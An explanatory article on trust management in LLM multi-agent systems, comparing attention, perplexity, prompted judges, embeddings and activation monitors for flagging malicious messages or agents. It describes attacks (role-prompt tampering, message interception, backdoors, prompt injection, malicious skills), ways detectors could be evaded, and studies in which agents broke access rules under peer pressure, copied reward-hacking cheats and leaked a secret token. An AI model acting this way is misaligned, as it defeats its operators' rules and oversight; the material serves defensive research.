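# Attention-based trust management in multi-agent systems built from large language models

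## Why language-model agents need a way to judge one another

Trust management in a group of AI agents means estimating how far each agent can rely on what the others send it, and then acting on the estimate. Each agent is a program driven by a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude. In an LLM-based multi-agent system, several agents exchange text messages to do a task such as writing software or answering hard questions by debate. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) proposed an attention-based method, which scores each message from the attention weights that a language model gives it. Other methods score the sender from its past results. Both approaches produce a trust score, a number the system can act on, for instance by blocking a message or removing an agent.

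### How the agents exchange messages

*A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model joined to a memory and to tools. The model itself keeps nothing between calls, so on each turn the surrounding program assembles a single text, the context, and passes it to the model. The context typically opens with a role prompt ("You review the code that the programmer sends you"), continues with the task and the earlier exchange, and ends with the other agents' latest messages. The program then copies the model's reply into the next agent's context. An agent therefore receives everything from its peers, the other agents in the system, only as text in the same stream as its own instructions.

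*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems built from language models, defines these systems by whether at least two separately addressable participants can affect one another's output. One model can play every role. This complicates trust because agents that share a model or a source of evidence can make the same mistakes, so agreement among four agents may be no stronger evidence than one agent's opinion.

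The pattern of who can send messages to whom is the system's topology. Four patterns come up again and again:

- In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next, so an error by the first agent reaches the last one through everybody in between.
- In a tree, agents at the bottom report to a parent, which sends a summary upward.
- In a star, every message goes through one central agent.
- In a complete topology, every agent can write to every other.

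Connecting four agents takes three links in a chain and six in a complete topology, where every agent is linked to every other. For ten agents, the numbers are nine and 45. The extra links let an agent check one peer against another, but they also give a bad message more routes to spread. In a star, whoever controls the central agent can alter everything the others receive.

### Tokens, heads and attention weights

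The language models in these systems are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head gives every token up to that point an attention weight between zero and one, and these weights sum to one. The head then combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights and passes the result to the model's next step.

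In a context of five tokens, two from the role prompt and three from a peer's message, one attention head might give the prompt tokens weights of 0.30 and 0.25 and the message tokens 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, for a message total of 0.45. Another head in the same layer might give the same message 0.80. Llama 3.1 8B, the small open model from Meta on which He and colleagues ran most of their tests, has 32 layers of 32 heads each, which makes 1,024 such sets of weights at every step. Their trust score uses the weights from the last input token to the message tokens. A large weight means that the head drew heavily on those tokens. It may have done so because they contradict the rest of the context, so a large weight does not mean that the model accepts the message's claims.

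### Where bad messages come from

Bad messages are often unintentional. Language models misstate facts and make arithmetic mistakes, and an agent that does this is unreliable. An agent is malicious if somebody has designed, instructed or compromised it to mislead the others. One of the attacks He and colleagues tested rewrites an agent's role prompt so that the agent adds subtle errors to its output. They ran it on four agents in a complete topology that answered physics questions without any defence. The error rate was 39.6% with no attack, and the attack success rate (the share of tasks on which an attack reaches its goal) was 68.3% under this one.

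An attacker can also intercept and rewrite messages between honest agents. In the same group, the success rate of this attack reached 94.6%, though that figure is not directly comparable with the error rate because this attack uses its own formula for success. A system that responds by lowering its trust in the apparent sender penalizes an innocent agent. Yang and colleagues describe a related case in which an outsider plants content that the system reads, and honest agents pass it along until it reaches one with access to a powerful tool.

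Some agents behave well at first and misbehave later. An attacker who can interfere with a model's training can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model produce an output the attacker chose. Yu and colleagues describe a variant that spreads its triggers over several turns of a conversation and acts only once all of them have appeared, so the agent's record shows no misbehavior until then. An agent may also start to misbehave without an attacker, after seeing what its peers are doing.

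### How far agents follow their peers

In experiments reported in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025), models gave some peers more weight than others, but relied on a poor cue to decide which. The claim by He and colleagues that multi-agent systems are weak because their agents treat all incoming messages alike is therefore too strong.

The benchmark in these experiments, KAIROS, imitates a quiz contest. Its test set holds 3,000 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers first recorded a model's answer to each question without any peers present. They then showed the model an invented history of earlier rounds, in which its peers had agreed with it 0 to 100% of the time, and asked the question again alongside the peers' new answers, some of which matched the model's original answer and some of which did not. The researchers tested five Qwen and Llama models,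 the largest with 14 billion parameters.

Two quantities describe what happened. Resistance, R, is the share of originally right answers that a model keeps, and utility, U, is the share of originally wrong answers that it corrects. If a fraction p of its answers was right at the start, its accuracy changes by

(1 − p) × U − p × (1 − R).

Suppose a model starts with 60 right answers out of 100. If it keeps 65% of them (R = 0.65) and corrects 30% of its 40 wrong answers (U = 0.30), it loses 21 right answers, gains 12 and ends with 51. Song and colleagues typically found a net loss like this.

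Past agreement made the model more likely to abandon a right answer. When peers proposed the most plausible wrong option, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model kept 67.5% of its right answers if those peers had never agreed with it before, and 54.0% if they always had. When peers proposed the least plausible wrong option, the share fell from 73.6% to 51.2%, so peers that had always agreed with the model misled it slightly more often with the least plausible option than with the most plausible one. Song and colleagues call this past agreement "trust". By that measure, a peer that shares every one of the model's mistakes would earn full trust. The models are small and, by late 2026, old, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current systems.

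*AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, an article by Check Point engineer Laurmaa, describes a test the company ran on an unnamed model that it calls a leading frontier model. Check Point sells security products, and the article ends by recommending one of them. The tested agent belonged to a finance team. Its instructions barred it from a folder that held a file it needed, so the permitted course was to report the obstacle and ask for help. Before each step, it read a board with updates from ten teammates, whose messages the researchers had written in advance.

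The agent opened the folder in 44% of runs when no teammate reversed its position. The rate rose to 74% when four teammates promised to comply and then reported that they had opened the file after all, and to 98% when eight did. Direct arguments reduced violations. In a separate series with a baseline of 33%, the rate fell to 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, to 9% when they weighed the pros and cons, and to 17% when one of them asked for a favour in return. In more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, the agent never named a teammate as its reason, and in about 90% of them it gave no reason.

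The few explanations it gave referred to an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. It may not have been simply conforming, since eight teammates changing course together could look like confirmation of that message. Laurmaa also reports that the team tuned the scenario towards a violation rate of about 50%, where an agent is easiest to sway. *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた*, a Japanese trade report from @IT that dates the announcement to 12 October 2026, rightly warns that the 98% figure comes from one model in one controlled scenario.

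*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), an independent preprint from Harvard Business School, found a similar effect. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent wrote code for a problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade code that merely produced the answer the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record still cheated.

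As in the Check Point test, the agents responded to conduct but not to encouragement. When the cheater endorsed the cheat in a chat message, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without the message. A warning from an honest agent that named the faulty test cut the number to 18. Vaid considers two explanations for the effect of conduct. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, or the record may simply supply working code that they had not found themselves.

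The effect was smaller when agents had no teammate's code to copy. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave every agent in a team a different impossible coding task. A scripted teammate then posted that it had cheated, posted that it had reported the problem honestly, or stayed silent. Across 420 teams and seven models, 66.2% of agents cheated after the confession, 55.7% after the honest message and 62.9% after silence. The teammate's behavior made a difference only for models that had not already settled on whether to cheat. The effect was probably smaller than Vaid's partly because agents saw a single chat message instead of accepted code. The instructions also told every agent that it had already failed three times, and most agents cheated whatever the teammate did, so a bad example had less room to raise the rate.

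Models also differ considerably. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat that had been accepted. TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* describes an experiment in which the research company AE Studio had coding agents guard a secret token while other agents on a forum offered them a solution in exchange for it. Agents gave the token away in 15% of 181 trials, compared with 2% on an ordinary forum, but GPT-6.1-Sol refused in all 50 of its trials. The open offer of exchange thus worked on some models, unlike the request for a returned favour in Check Point's test.

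Peers can also improve an agent's conduct. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a contribution game in which a Qwen model that never cooperated on its own cooperated fully when grouped with four cooperative models under an elected manager. Even without a manager, four Claude agents kept one Qwen agent at 99.5% cooperation over 20 rounds. An agent that ignored its peers would lose this influence and any corrections they could offer. The aim is therefore closer to trust calibration, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes as matching the trust placed in another agent to that agent's true capability.

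### Messages, agents and reputation

A system can give a trust score to a message or to an agent. A message score depends on the text and its context, so it works for a peer that the receiver has never met, and it can catch an altered message from an honest sender. An agent score summarises a trust record, the stored history of one agent's scores or results. If 17 of a peer's 20 messages were sound, a simple agent score is 17/20 = 0.85, where a higher score is better. This helps with a claim that nobody can check from the message alone, such as a plausible figure from a database. An agent score doesn't help with a new peer, and it stays high for a while after a reliable peer starts sending bad messages. He and colleagues score each message and also score each agent by the share of its recent messages that the system flagged, so a higher agent score is worse.

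Trust is one observer's own estimate, so it also differs from reputation, which is a track record that several observers share. Suppose agent A has had ten dealings with agent D, nine of them good, and sets its trust in D at 0.9. Agent B reports four good dealings out of ten, and agent C reports eleven out of twenty. Combining all three records gives 24 good dealings out of 40, a reputation of 0.6. The gap may mean that D treats A better than the others, or that B is lying about D, and A cannot tell which from the totals alone.

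Researchers on computational trust studied this problem long before language models, mostly for programs that trade services. REGRET, published by Sabater and Sierra in 2001, adds information about an agent's social ties to direct experience. FIRE, by Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), combines direct experience with witness reports, rules about roles, and references supplied by the agent being judged. TRAVOS, by Teacy and colleagues (2006), uses counts of past successes and failures to estimate the probability that an agent will behave well, and it discounts witnesses whose earlier reports proved inaccurate. All three assume that a client can tell afterwards whether a service went well, but a language-model agent often cannot tell whether a peer's answer was good.

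## Choosing between attention and other signals

Attention weights are one of several signals that a system can use to judge a message. The system can also measure how predictable the text is, compare the message with others, inspect the sender's internal state, or ask a language model for a verdict. The choice depends partly on access. Anyone with the text can ask a model for a verdict, but attention weights and internal states are available only from a model that the operator can run and inspect. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the parameters of their main models, so an operator may have to rule out some signals even if they are accurate.

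### Perplexity and a model's ratings

A-Trust is a score that He and colleagues compute by feeding averaged attention weights to six small classifiers. It gives the probability that a message has each of six kinds of fault (irrelevance, unclear wording, poor language, faulty logic, bias and factual error), so higher scores are worse. The researchers compared it with two alternatives on their own dataset of more than 20,000 messages.

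One alternative was perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. If the model gives the n tokens of a message the probabilities P₁ to Pₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ log Pᵢ).

One alternative to attention was perplexity, which rises as the model assigns lower probabilities to a message's tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If every token has a probability of 0.1, it is 10. High perplexity counts against a message because the model is expected to give garbled or irrelevant text a low probability, but a fluent falsehood may still have low perplexity. The other alternative was to show GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the message and its context and ask for a percentage rating on each of six criteria.

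A-Trust separated faulty from sound messages most clearly. GPT-4o's ratings of the two overlapped much more, and for some kinds of fault they hardly differed. In tests on groups of agents working together, A-Trust flagged 77 to 90% of malicious messages, compared with 43 to 65% for perplexity and 50 to 68% for GPT-4o. It also flagged 7 to 10% of harmless messages, compared with 2 to 6% for perplexity and 4 to 10% for GPT-4o. Perplexity's lower detection rate may partly reflect a stricter threshold, since a looser one would have raised both of its figures. A stricter threshold doesn't explain GPT-4o's result on physics questions with agents arranged in a chain, where it flagged more harmless messages than A-Trust (9.4% against 7.1%) but caught only 52.9% of the messages that an attacker had intercepted and rewritten, compared with 84.3% for A-Trust.

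However, the comparison does not isolate the value of attention. A-Trust's classifiers were trained on labelled examples from the same dataset, by default 1,500 faulty messages and 1,500 others for each kind of fault. GPT-4o received no examples, and perplexity requires training only a threshold. Some of A-Trust's lead may therefore come from training, and fitting the same classifiers to GPT-4o's six ratings would show how much. He and colleagues also interpret the gap as a mismatch between a model's attention and its output, which they call a form of hallucination. But the attention weights came from Llama 3.1 8B and the ratings from GPT-4o, so the gap cannot show that either model's output conflicted with its own attention.

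A-Trust took 0.41 seconds per message on average, perplexity 0.053 seconds and the GPT-4o ratings 11.71 seconds. The prompt also asked GPT-4o to justify each rating in one to three sentences, or up to 18 sentences per message, so a prompt that asked only for the percentages would have been faster. Perplexity and A-Trust used the same model, and neither requires it to generate text. A-Trust may take longer than perplexity because it extracts attention weights, which fast software for running transformers normally does not store.

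### A prompted judge on other data

A prompted model did much better in Gosmar and Dahl's (2026) test, reported in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*. In their design, a sentinel agent reads the messages that other agents exchange and reports suspicious ones to a coordinator. They tested it on 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages, all written by the language model Grok 4.7. The harmless messages were deliberately difficult and included quoted attacks and authorised data exports. The judging model gave each message a risk score between 0 and 1 for each of five kinds of attack.

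Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, caught 419 of the 500 attacks (83.8%) and flagged 57 of the 500 harmless messages (11.4%). It caught all 100 attempts to extract data and 160 of 200 prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to override an agent's own. Its lowest rate was on false or unsupported statements and prompts designed to elicit them, where it caught 68 of 100. It was also poor at naming the type of attack. It correctly labeled only 8 of 50 attacks that involved a false identity, so a system that chose its response by the label would often choose the wrong one.

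These rates are close to A-Trust's, but the two datasets test different things. Most of the attacks on A-Trust planted errors in agents' answers, whereas most of Gosmar and Dahl's tried to make an agent break its rules or leak data. Neither team tested the other's method. The sentinel result shows that the weak GPT-4o ratings are not representative of prompted judges in general. However, it may overstate how well such judges perform, because text written by one language model may be easier for another to classify than attacks written by people.

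Results for a second model, Qwen3 8B, show how much a prompted judge depends on its threshold. At the default settings it caught 43.4% of the attacks, with a false alarm rate of 2.2%. Gosmar and Dahl then chose a lower threshold on half of the corpus and applied it to the other half, where the detection rate rose from 39.7% to 68.9% and the false alarm rate from 1.6% to 4.1%. Many of the missed attacks had scored just below the default threshold. A badly placed threshold could also have lowered GPT-4o's detection rates in the A-Trust comparison, but it would not explain why the ratings themselves overlapped.

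On a laptop, Gemma took 9.47 seconds per message. Nearly all of that time went to generating the answer, which was about 130 tokens long, at roughly 14 tokens per second. Four simple text patterns took well under a millisecond but caught only 26% of attacks and flagged 10% of harmless messages. Running the two most precise patterns first settled 89 of the 1,000 messages without a call to Gemma and did not change the overall result.

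### Embeddings and the sender's confidence

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A separate program computes it from the text alone, so embeddings work with any agent, whether its model is open or closed. Defences such as G-Safeguard combine the embeddings with a map of which agents wrote to which and look for unusual messages.

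*When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, ICML 2026) found that defences based on embeddings fail when malicious messages resemble harmless ones. Earlier tests had used attackers with an obvious style, so a wide gap separated the embeddings of malicious and harmless messages. A detector could draw its boundary almost anywhere in that gap without making a mistake. Once in use, the same detector accepts any malicious message that lands on the harmless side of the boundary. High accuracy against obvious attackers is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch careful ones.

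Zhang and colleagues use the sender's confidence instead of embeddings. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability p to every possible next token. The entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how widely the model spreads probability across these tokens. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, the entropy is about 0.13, and if they have 0.5 each, it is 0.69. The method averages the highest entropies in a message and converts the result into a confidence score that rises as entropy falls. The system then either withholds messages with low confidence or shows the score to the receiving agent and tells it to discount uncertain messages.

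This made the groups more robust across several models, datasets and topologies. However, the method needs the sender's full token probabilities, which providers of closed models disclose only in part or not at all. It will also miss an agent that is wrong but certain. The signal fades over the rounds as honest agents repeat the malicious content, and it fades faster when many agents are linked, so checking in the first round is more useful than checking later.

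### The sender's activations

Activations are the numbers that a model computes in each layer as it processes text. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, described a detector called AcMAS that reads them from the agent itself while it writes. A-Trust, by contrast, has a separate model read the finished message. The procedure is simple:

1. Run the agents on tasks without an attack and record the final-layer activations at the last token of each response.
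2. Scale each record to the same length and average the records to get a picture of normal behaviour.
3. In use, compute one minus the cosine similarity between an agent's current activations and that average. The result is 0 when the two point the same way, and high is bad.
4. Flag the agent if the result exceeds 0.12.

The system passes an agent with a similarity of 0.93 (a distance of 0.07) and flags one with a similarity of 0.80 (a distance of 0.20).

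In five attack tests on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, AcMAS caught 92 to 95% of compromised agents with false alarm rates of 4 to 7%. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.92 to 0.95. On the same attacks, G-Safeguard caught 78 to 82% when agents worked in fixed rounds, but raised false alarms on 20 to 26% of harmless cases. When agents worked at their own pace, it caught 49 to 55% with a false alarm rate of 45 to 50%, little better than guessing. AcMAS's developers ran these tests of G-Safeguard, a rival method, but the results agree with what Zhang and colleagues found about embeddings. Xu and colleagues did not compare AcMAS with A-Trust.

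Reading the activations took 2.3 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and comparing them took less than 1 millisecond more. The added time is small because the agent computes the activations anyway. F1 was 0.95 with the final layer, 0.86 with middle layers and 0.71 with early ones. About 50 attack-free runs were enough to build a good average.

In fixed rounds, AcMAS keeps updating its average with agents it has judged normal. Removing these updates lowered F1 on the question-answering dataset HotPotQA from 0.95 to 0.87. The version for agents that work at their own pace never updates its average, yet it reached 0.93 on the same dataset, which is hard to explain.

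AcMAS needs access to the internals of every agent it protects. Its accuracy drops at first on an unfamiliar kind of task and recovers after new attack-free runs. Xu and colleagues also leave open what happens if an attacker shifts an agent's activations gradually. If an attacker rewrites a message in transit, the sender's activations will look normal, so AcMAS could detect the attack only through its effect on the receiver.

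The table compares the signals. The first three rows come from one test and the last two from another, and the times come from different machines.

| Signal | Access needed | Time per check | Detection rate and false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, He and colleagues | An open scoring model | 0.41 s | 77–90%, 7–10% |
| Perplexity, He and colleagues | A scoring model that gives token probabilities | 0.053 s | 43–65%, 2–6% |
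| GPT-4o ratings, He and colleagues | The text | 11.71 s | 50–68%, 4–10% |
| Prompted Gemma 4 12B, Gosmar and Dahl | The text | 9.47 s | 83.8%, 11.4% |
| Embeddings in fixed rounds (G-Safeguard), Xu and colleagues | The text | Not given | 78–82%, 20–26% |
| Activations, Xu and colleagues | The agent's own internals | About 3 ms | 92–95%, 4–7% |

### Objections to averaged attention

A-Trust reduces the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B to 32 numbers by averaging all the heads that share an index. The fifth number, for example, is the average of head 5 across all 32 layers. These heads have nothing in common except their index. A programmer could renumber the heads within one layer, moving their parameters with them, without changing the model's output, but A-Trust's 32 numbers would change.

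The averages can still be useful, because the numbering stays fixed for any one model and a classifier can learn any pattern that survives the averaging. But they can't support the claim by He and colleagues that individual heads specialise, such as head 21 in unclear messages and head 27 in bad writing, because each of those "heads" is an average of 32, one from each layer. Averaging may also discard useful information, since a weight of 0.09 in one layer and 0.01 in another gives the same mean as the reverse. He and colleagues consider Gemma 3 4B less suitable for scoring because it has only 8 heads, but that limit follows largely from the averaging. Keeping the layers apart would give 8 values for each layer. Training a classifier on all 1,024 Llama values would show how much useful information the averaging discards.

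Message length is a more serious problem. Attention weights sum to one over the whole context, so every extra token leaves less for the others. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 200 context tokens and a message. Each token gets 1/210 (0.0048) if the message has 10 tokens and 1/400 (0.0025) if it has 200. A-Trust takes a geometric mean over the message's tokens, so the short message gets a value nearly twice as high regardless of its content. He and colleagues report that untrustworthy messages draw more attention than sound ones, but the same result would appear if the untrustworthy messages were shorter.

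In the dataset used by He and colleagues, some of the differences in attention between sound and faulty messages probably reflect the messages' source and length. The factual errors come from FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking, and the biased messages from StereoSet, a collection of stereotyped sentences. GPT-4o generated the examples for the other four faults. One factual error printed in the paper is a four-word claim that Kim Jong-il is alive, while the printed sound message is a three-paragraph answer about giraffes. The line that introduces the task also differs between the two. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise where a message came from instead of what is wrong with it. The paper reports no control with messages of matched length. Its significance tests show a very strong link between the averaged attention weights and the label for factual error, but weights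 that merely reflected length would produce such a link too.

Length is unlikely to explain all of the classifiers' success. The off-topic message printed in the paper is six sentences long, not much shorter than the sound one. The classifiers also caught most malicious messages in attacks and on tasks that were not in the training data, where a detector that had only learned to tell the source collections apart should have failed. But attacks can also change message length. One tested attack tries to make the agents refuse the task, and refusals tend to be short. Training a classifier only on token counts would be a simple way to measure how much length contributes.

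### Whether attention explains a decision

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain what a model does. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if the weights do explain the output, the words with the highest weights should also affect it most, and different weights should produce a different output. They tested both predictions on recurrent networks, an older type of language model. The rankings of words by weight and by effect agreed only weakly, with averages from 0.08 to 0.47 on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

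Jain and Wallace also searched for substitute weights that left the output unchanged. In one negative film review, the model's attention was on the word "waste". They moved it to "was", and the model still gave the review practically the same score. The two words cannot both be the reason for the score, so they concluded that a map of attention weights can mislead anyone who reads it as an explanation of the output. In simpler networks that average their inputs, the rankings agreed better, at 0.48 to 0.84.

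Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on what counts as one, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model. They proposed four tests, including a comparison with uniform weights and a check of how much the weights vary when the same model is retrained from a different random start. They agreed that substitute weights exist, but these did poorly in a simple diagnostic model, which suggests that the original weights held information the substitutes lacked. They concluded that the earlier work had not disproved attention's usefulness, but did not claim to have shown that attention is an explanation.

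According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), the dispute was really about whether attention identifies the input words responsible for an output. It recommends saliency methods for that purpose, since they were designed to measure each word's importance. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) expected the debate to continue for some time.

A-Trust can work whichever side is right, because it uses attention to predict a label. The attention only has to vary with that label, and the test is whether A-Trust sorts new messages correctly. The substitute weights in the film review prove that the model could have reached the same output with other weights, but a detector reads only the weights that the model actually produced. If those differ consistently between sound and faulty messages, they are useful even if they play no part in the model's answer.

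Nobody knows why predicting trust from attention works or when it will stop working. If a detector relies on message length, an attacker can defeat it by writing longer messages. An operator also can't learn from the detector why it flagged a message. A-Trust does report a suspected type of fault, but the types come from the labels in its training data, and the attention weights do not show which words in the message are at fault.

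### Using attention to decide what to check

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, June 2026) uses attention to choose which text a larger model should check, rather than to decide whether the text is malicious. Agents can load skills, which are packages of instructions that strangers publish on online marketplaces. A malicious skill hides a few harmful commands among many ordinary ones. The method splits a skill into short passages and has a small open model, with half a billion parameters, read the whole text. It then ranks the passages by the attention they receive and sends the top few to the larger model, which judges whether any is malicious.

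In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills, ranking passages by attention put the harmful passage first in only 19% of the skills but in the top ten in 95%. Ranking by a count of suspicious keywords put it first in 48%, but even a longer list never included it in more than 86%, because passages without a keyword are left out. Attention therefore works well here for shortlisting passages but poorly for identifying the harmful one. The model that judged the passages was the weaker part of the system, catching only 57% of the malicious skills when given the top ten passages, compared with 48% when it judged every passage.

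Etteib and colleagues then scanned 134,934 published skills, with the judge reading five passages from each. They reviewed 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious, including 82 that posed as ordinary tools. Another 27 were false alarms, 80 were security tools that can be used for attack or defence, and 121 remained in dispute. The stated precision of 83% counts only the confirmed cases and the false alarms. It would be 36% if all the disputed skills and security tools were harmless. Reading passages instead of full skills cut the judge's token use by a factor of 2.84 and its estimated cost from $76 to $34.

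The short list also seems to have helped the judge. It found 109 of the 131 malicious skills when it read the list and 81 when it read the full text, where long stretches of harmless documentation surrounded the commands. Nobody knows how many malicious skills both methods missed, because the reviewers looked only at flagged skills.

The same study shows that a method's performance can depend heavily on its setting. Attention Tracker, an earlier detector that looks for instructions that draw a model's attention away from the user's request, scored 0.564 on skills, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Everything in a skill is an instruction, so attention to instructions doesn't distinguish an attack. Messages between agents often contain legitimate instructions too ("Rewrite this function and run the tests again"), so any attention-based filter on them may fail in the same way.

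### Scoring messages from closed models

An operator whose agents run on closed models can still use attention, because the model that scores a message doesn't have to be the one that wrote it. The operator runs an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B alongside the agents and gives it a copy of each message, together with the task, a neutral role prompt and the earlier exchange. The open model processes this text once, without generating any text. The operator computes a score from the open model's attention weights, then delivers or blocks the message. He et al. used this arrangement to score GPT-4o agents with Llama.

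Perplexity and embeddings also need only the text, while AcMAS and the confidence score require access to the sender's internal computations as it writes. Xu and colleagues point out that many systems keep sensitive work on local open models and send only the harder tasks to closed ones. AcMAS could protect the local agents in such a system, but agents running on closed models would need another method.

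A separate, small scoring model may respond to a message differently from the agent that receives it. It may also contain less knowledge than the agents' own model, which matters most for judging facts. Factual error was A-Trust's weakest category on its own dataset, where it wrongly flagged 33% of the messages that had no such error. He and colleagues therefore send doubtful factual cases to another model with web search, which makes part of the traffic depend on a closed service and wait for its response. An operator can replace the agents' model without retraining the classifiers, but replacing the scoring model requires new classifiers because the old and new models' attention heads don't correspond.

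## Scoring an agent from its past results

To score an agent from its past results, the system needs a way to judge how good each result was and a rule for turning those judgments into a score.

### Where the feedback comes from

The most reliable feedback comes from tasks with known answers. An operator can mix such tasks into the normal work, or wait until the true answer to a real task becomes known. But a group of agents is needed only for questions that don't already have answers, so the record may rest on tasks unlike the ones that matter. It may also cover few tasks. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) revealed the right answers for between 5% and 100% of tasks, and its method chose better answers as the share rose.

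A judge model can grade results that have no known answer, but its mistakes also enter the agent's record. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, to grade teams of weaker models. When they replaced it with the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 54%. The weaker judge sometimes returned malformed grades, such as two numbers for a team of five. GPT-4o mini also gave full marks to many programs that did not work, although it had a reference solution and test functions to compare them with. A stronger judge would make fewer mistakes, but Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that it might be simpler to have that model do the task itself.

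Scoring an agent by its agreement with the group requires neither known answers nor a judge, but it fails when most of the group is wrong. If seven of ten agents share a misconception, the three that are right lose trust, and their votes count for less on the next question. Agents that collude can also raise one another's scores by agreeing with each other.

Task outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests, are closer to what the operator wants, but faulty work can still have a good outcome. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a threshold. A program that also accepts a gap equal to the threshold can pass the public example and fail later. In Vaid's experiments, correct code could not pass the faulty test, so a record of passed tests would have favoured agents that cheated. An outcome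 also comes from the whole group's work, so the system still has to decide how much of it to credit to each agent.

### The Beta estimate

The simplest rule counts good and bad results. Suppose that before any results arrive, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, an assumption known as a flat prior. After g good and b bad results, the estimate of the agent's success rate is

m = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2),

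and its standard deviation is

√(m(1 − m) / (g + b + 3)).

The name comes from the Beta distribution, which describes the remaining uncertainty about an agent's true success rate. Jøsang and Ismail built a reputation system on it in 2002. An agent with 8 good and 2 bad results gets a score of 9/12 = 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.12. An agent with 80 good and 20 bad results gets 81/102 = 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Both succeeded 80% of the time, but a true rate of 0.6 is quite plausible for the first agent and extremely unlikely for the second.

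A new agent scores 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.29. An agent with 50 good and 50 bad results also scores 0.5, so a system that uses only the estimate treats an unknown agent like a mediocre one. A more cautious system could subtract one standard deviation from the estimate, which puts the new agent at 0.21, the agent with ten results at 0.63 and the agent with a hundred at 0.75. TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for online games, subtracts three standard deviations. Subtracting can shut new agents out permanently if only high scorers get work, because they never build a record. The problem is smaller in groups where every agent answers every question, since the system can grade an answer without using it.

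Old results become misleading when an agent changes, for example because its provider updates the model. A common remedy is to multiply the counts of good and bad results by a factor below one before adding each new result. With a factor of 0.9, a result loses half its weight after about seven more results, and the two counts settle at a total of ten. An agent whose counts have settled at 8 good and 2 bad drops from a score of 0.75 to 0.32 after ten failures in a row. Without forgetting, the agent with 80 good and 20 bad results would drop only to 0.72. Forgetting also keeps the score from becoming precise. At 0.75, its standard deviation stays at about 0.12 however long the agent works.

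A single score also hides differences between types of task. Feng and colleagues tested three small models on 2,963 tasks and recorded how often each was right:

| Type of task | Gemma 3 4B | Phi-4-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 81.0% | 61.9% | 71.0% |
| Questions about a text (SQuAD) | 12.8% | 83.7% | 50.9% |
| Programming (APPS) | 25.9% | 8.1% | 17.7% |
| All tasks | 40.1% | 51.8% | 46.9% |

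Phi has the best overall score but is the worst of the three models at maths and programming. Always choosing Phi would get 52% of answers right, while choosing the best model for each type of task would get 64%. But separate scores take longer to become reliable. A score based on thirty results, 24 of them good, has a standard deviation of 0.07. If those results are divided among three types of task, each score is based on about ten results and has a standard deviation of about 0.12.

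### Dividing the credit for a shared answer

Credibility scoring, the method that Ebrahimi and colleagues propose, starts from one reward for the group's final answer. The reward r runs from −1 for a misleading answer to 1 for a good one. Every agent has a credibility score C, where high is good, which starts at 0.5. After each question, the system estimates the agent's contribution s to the final answer and updates the score:

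new C = old C × (1 + η × s × r).

The learning rate η sets how fast the score changes.

If the agents answer without talking to one another, s can be a Shapley value, a measure from game theory. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the group's reward over every order in which the agents could join. Suppose A alone would earn 1, B alone −1, and the two together 1. If A joins first, A adds 1 and B adds 0. If B joins first, B adds −1 and A adds 2. The averages are 1.5 for A and −0.5 for B, which sum to the group's reward.

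The calculation requires a reward for every possible subgroup of agents, and there are 31 subgroups for five agents and 1,023 for ten. If the agents talk to each other, each subgroup would also have to hold its own discussion, so a judge model instead reads the log and assigns each agent a share of the contribution.

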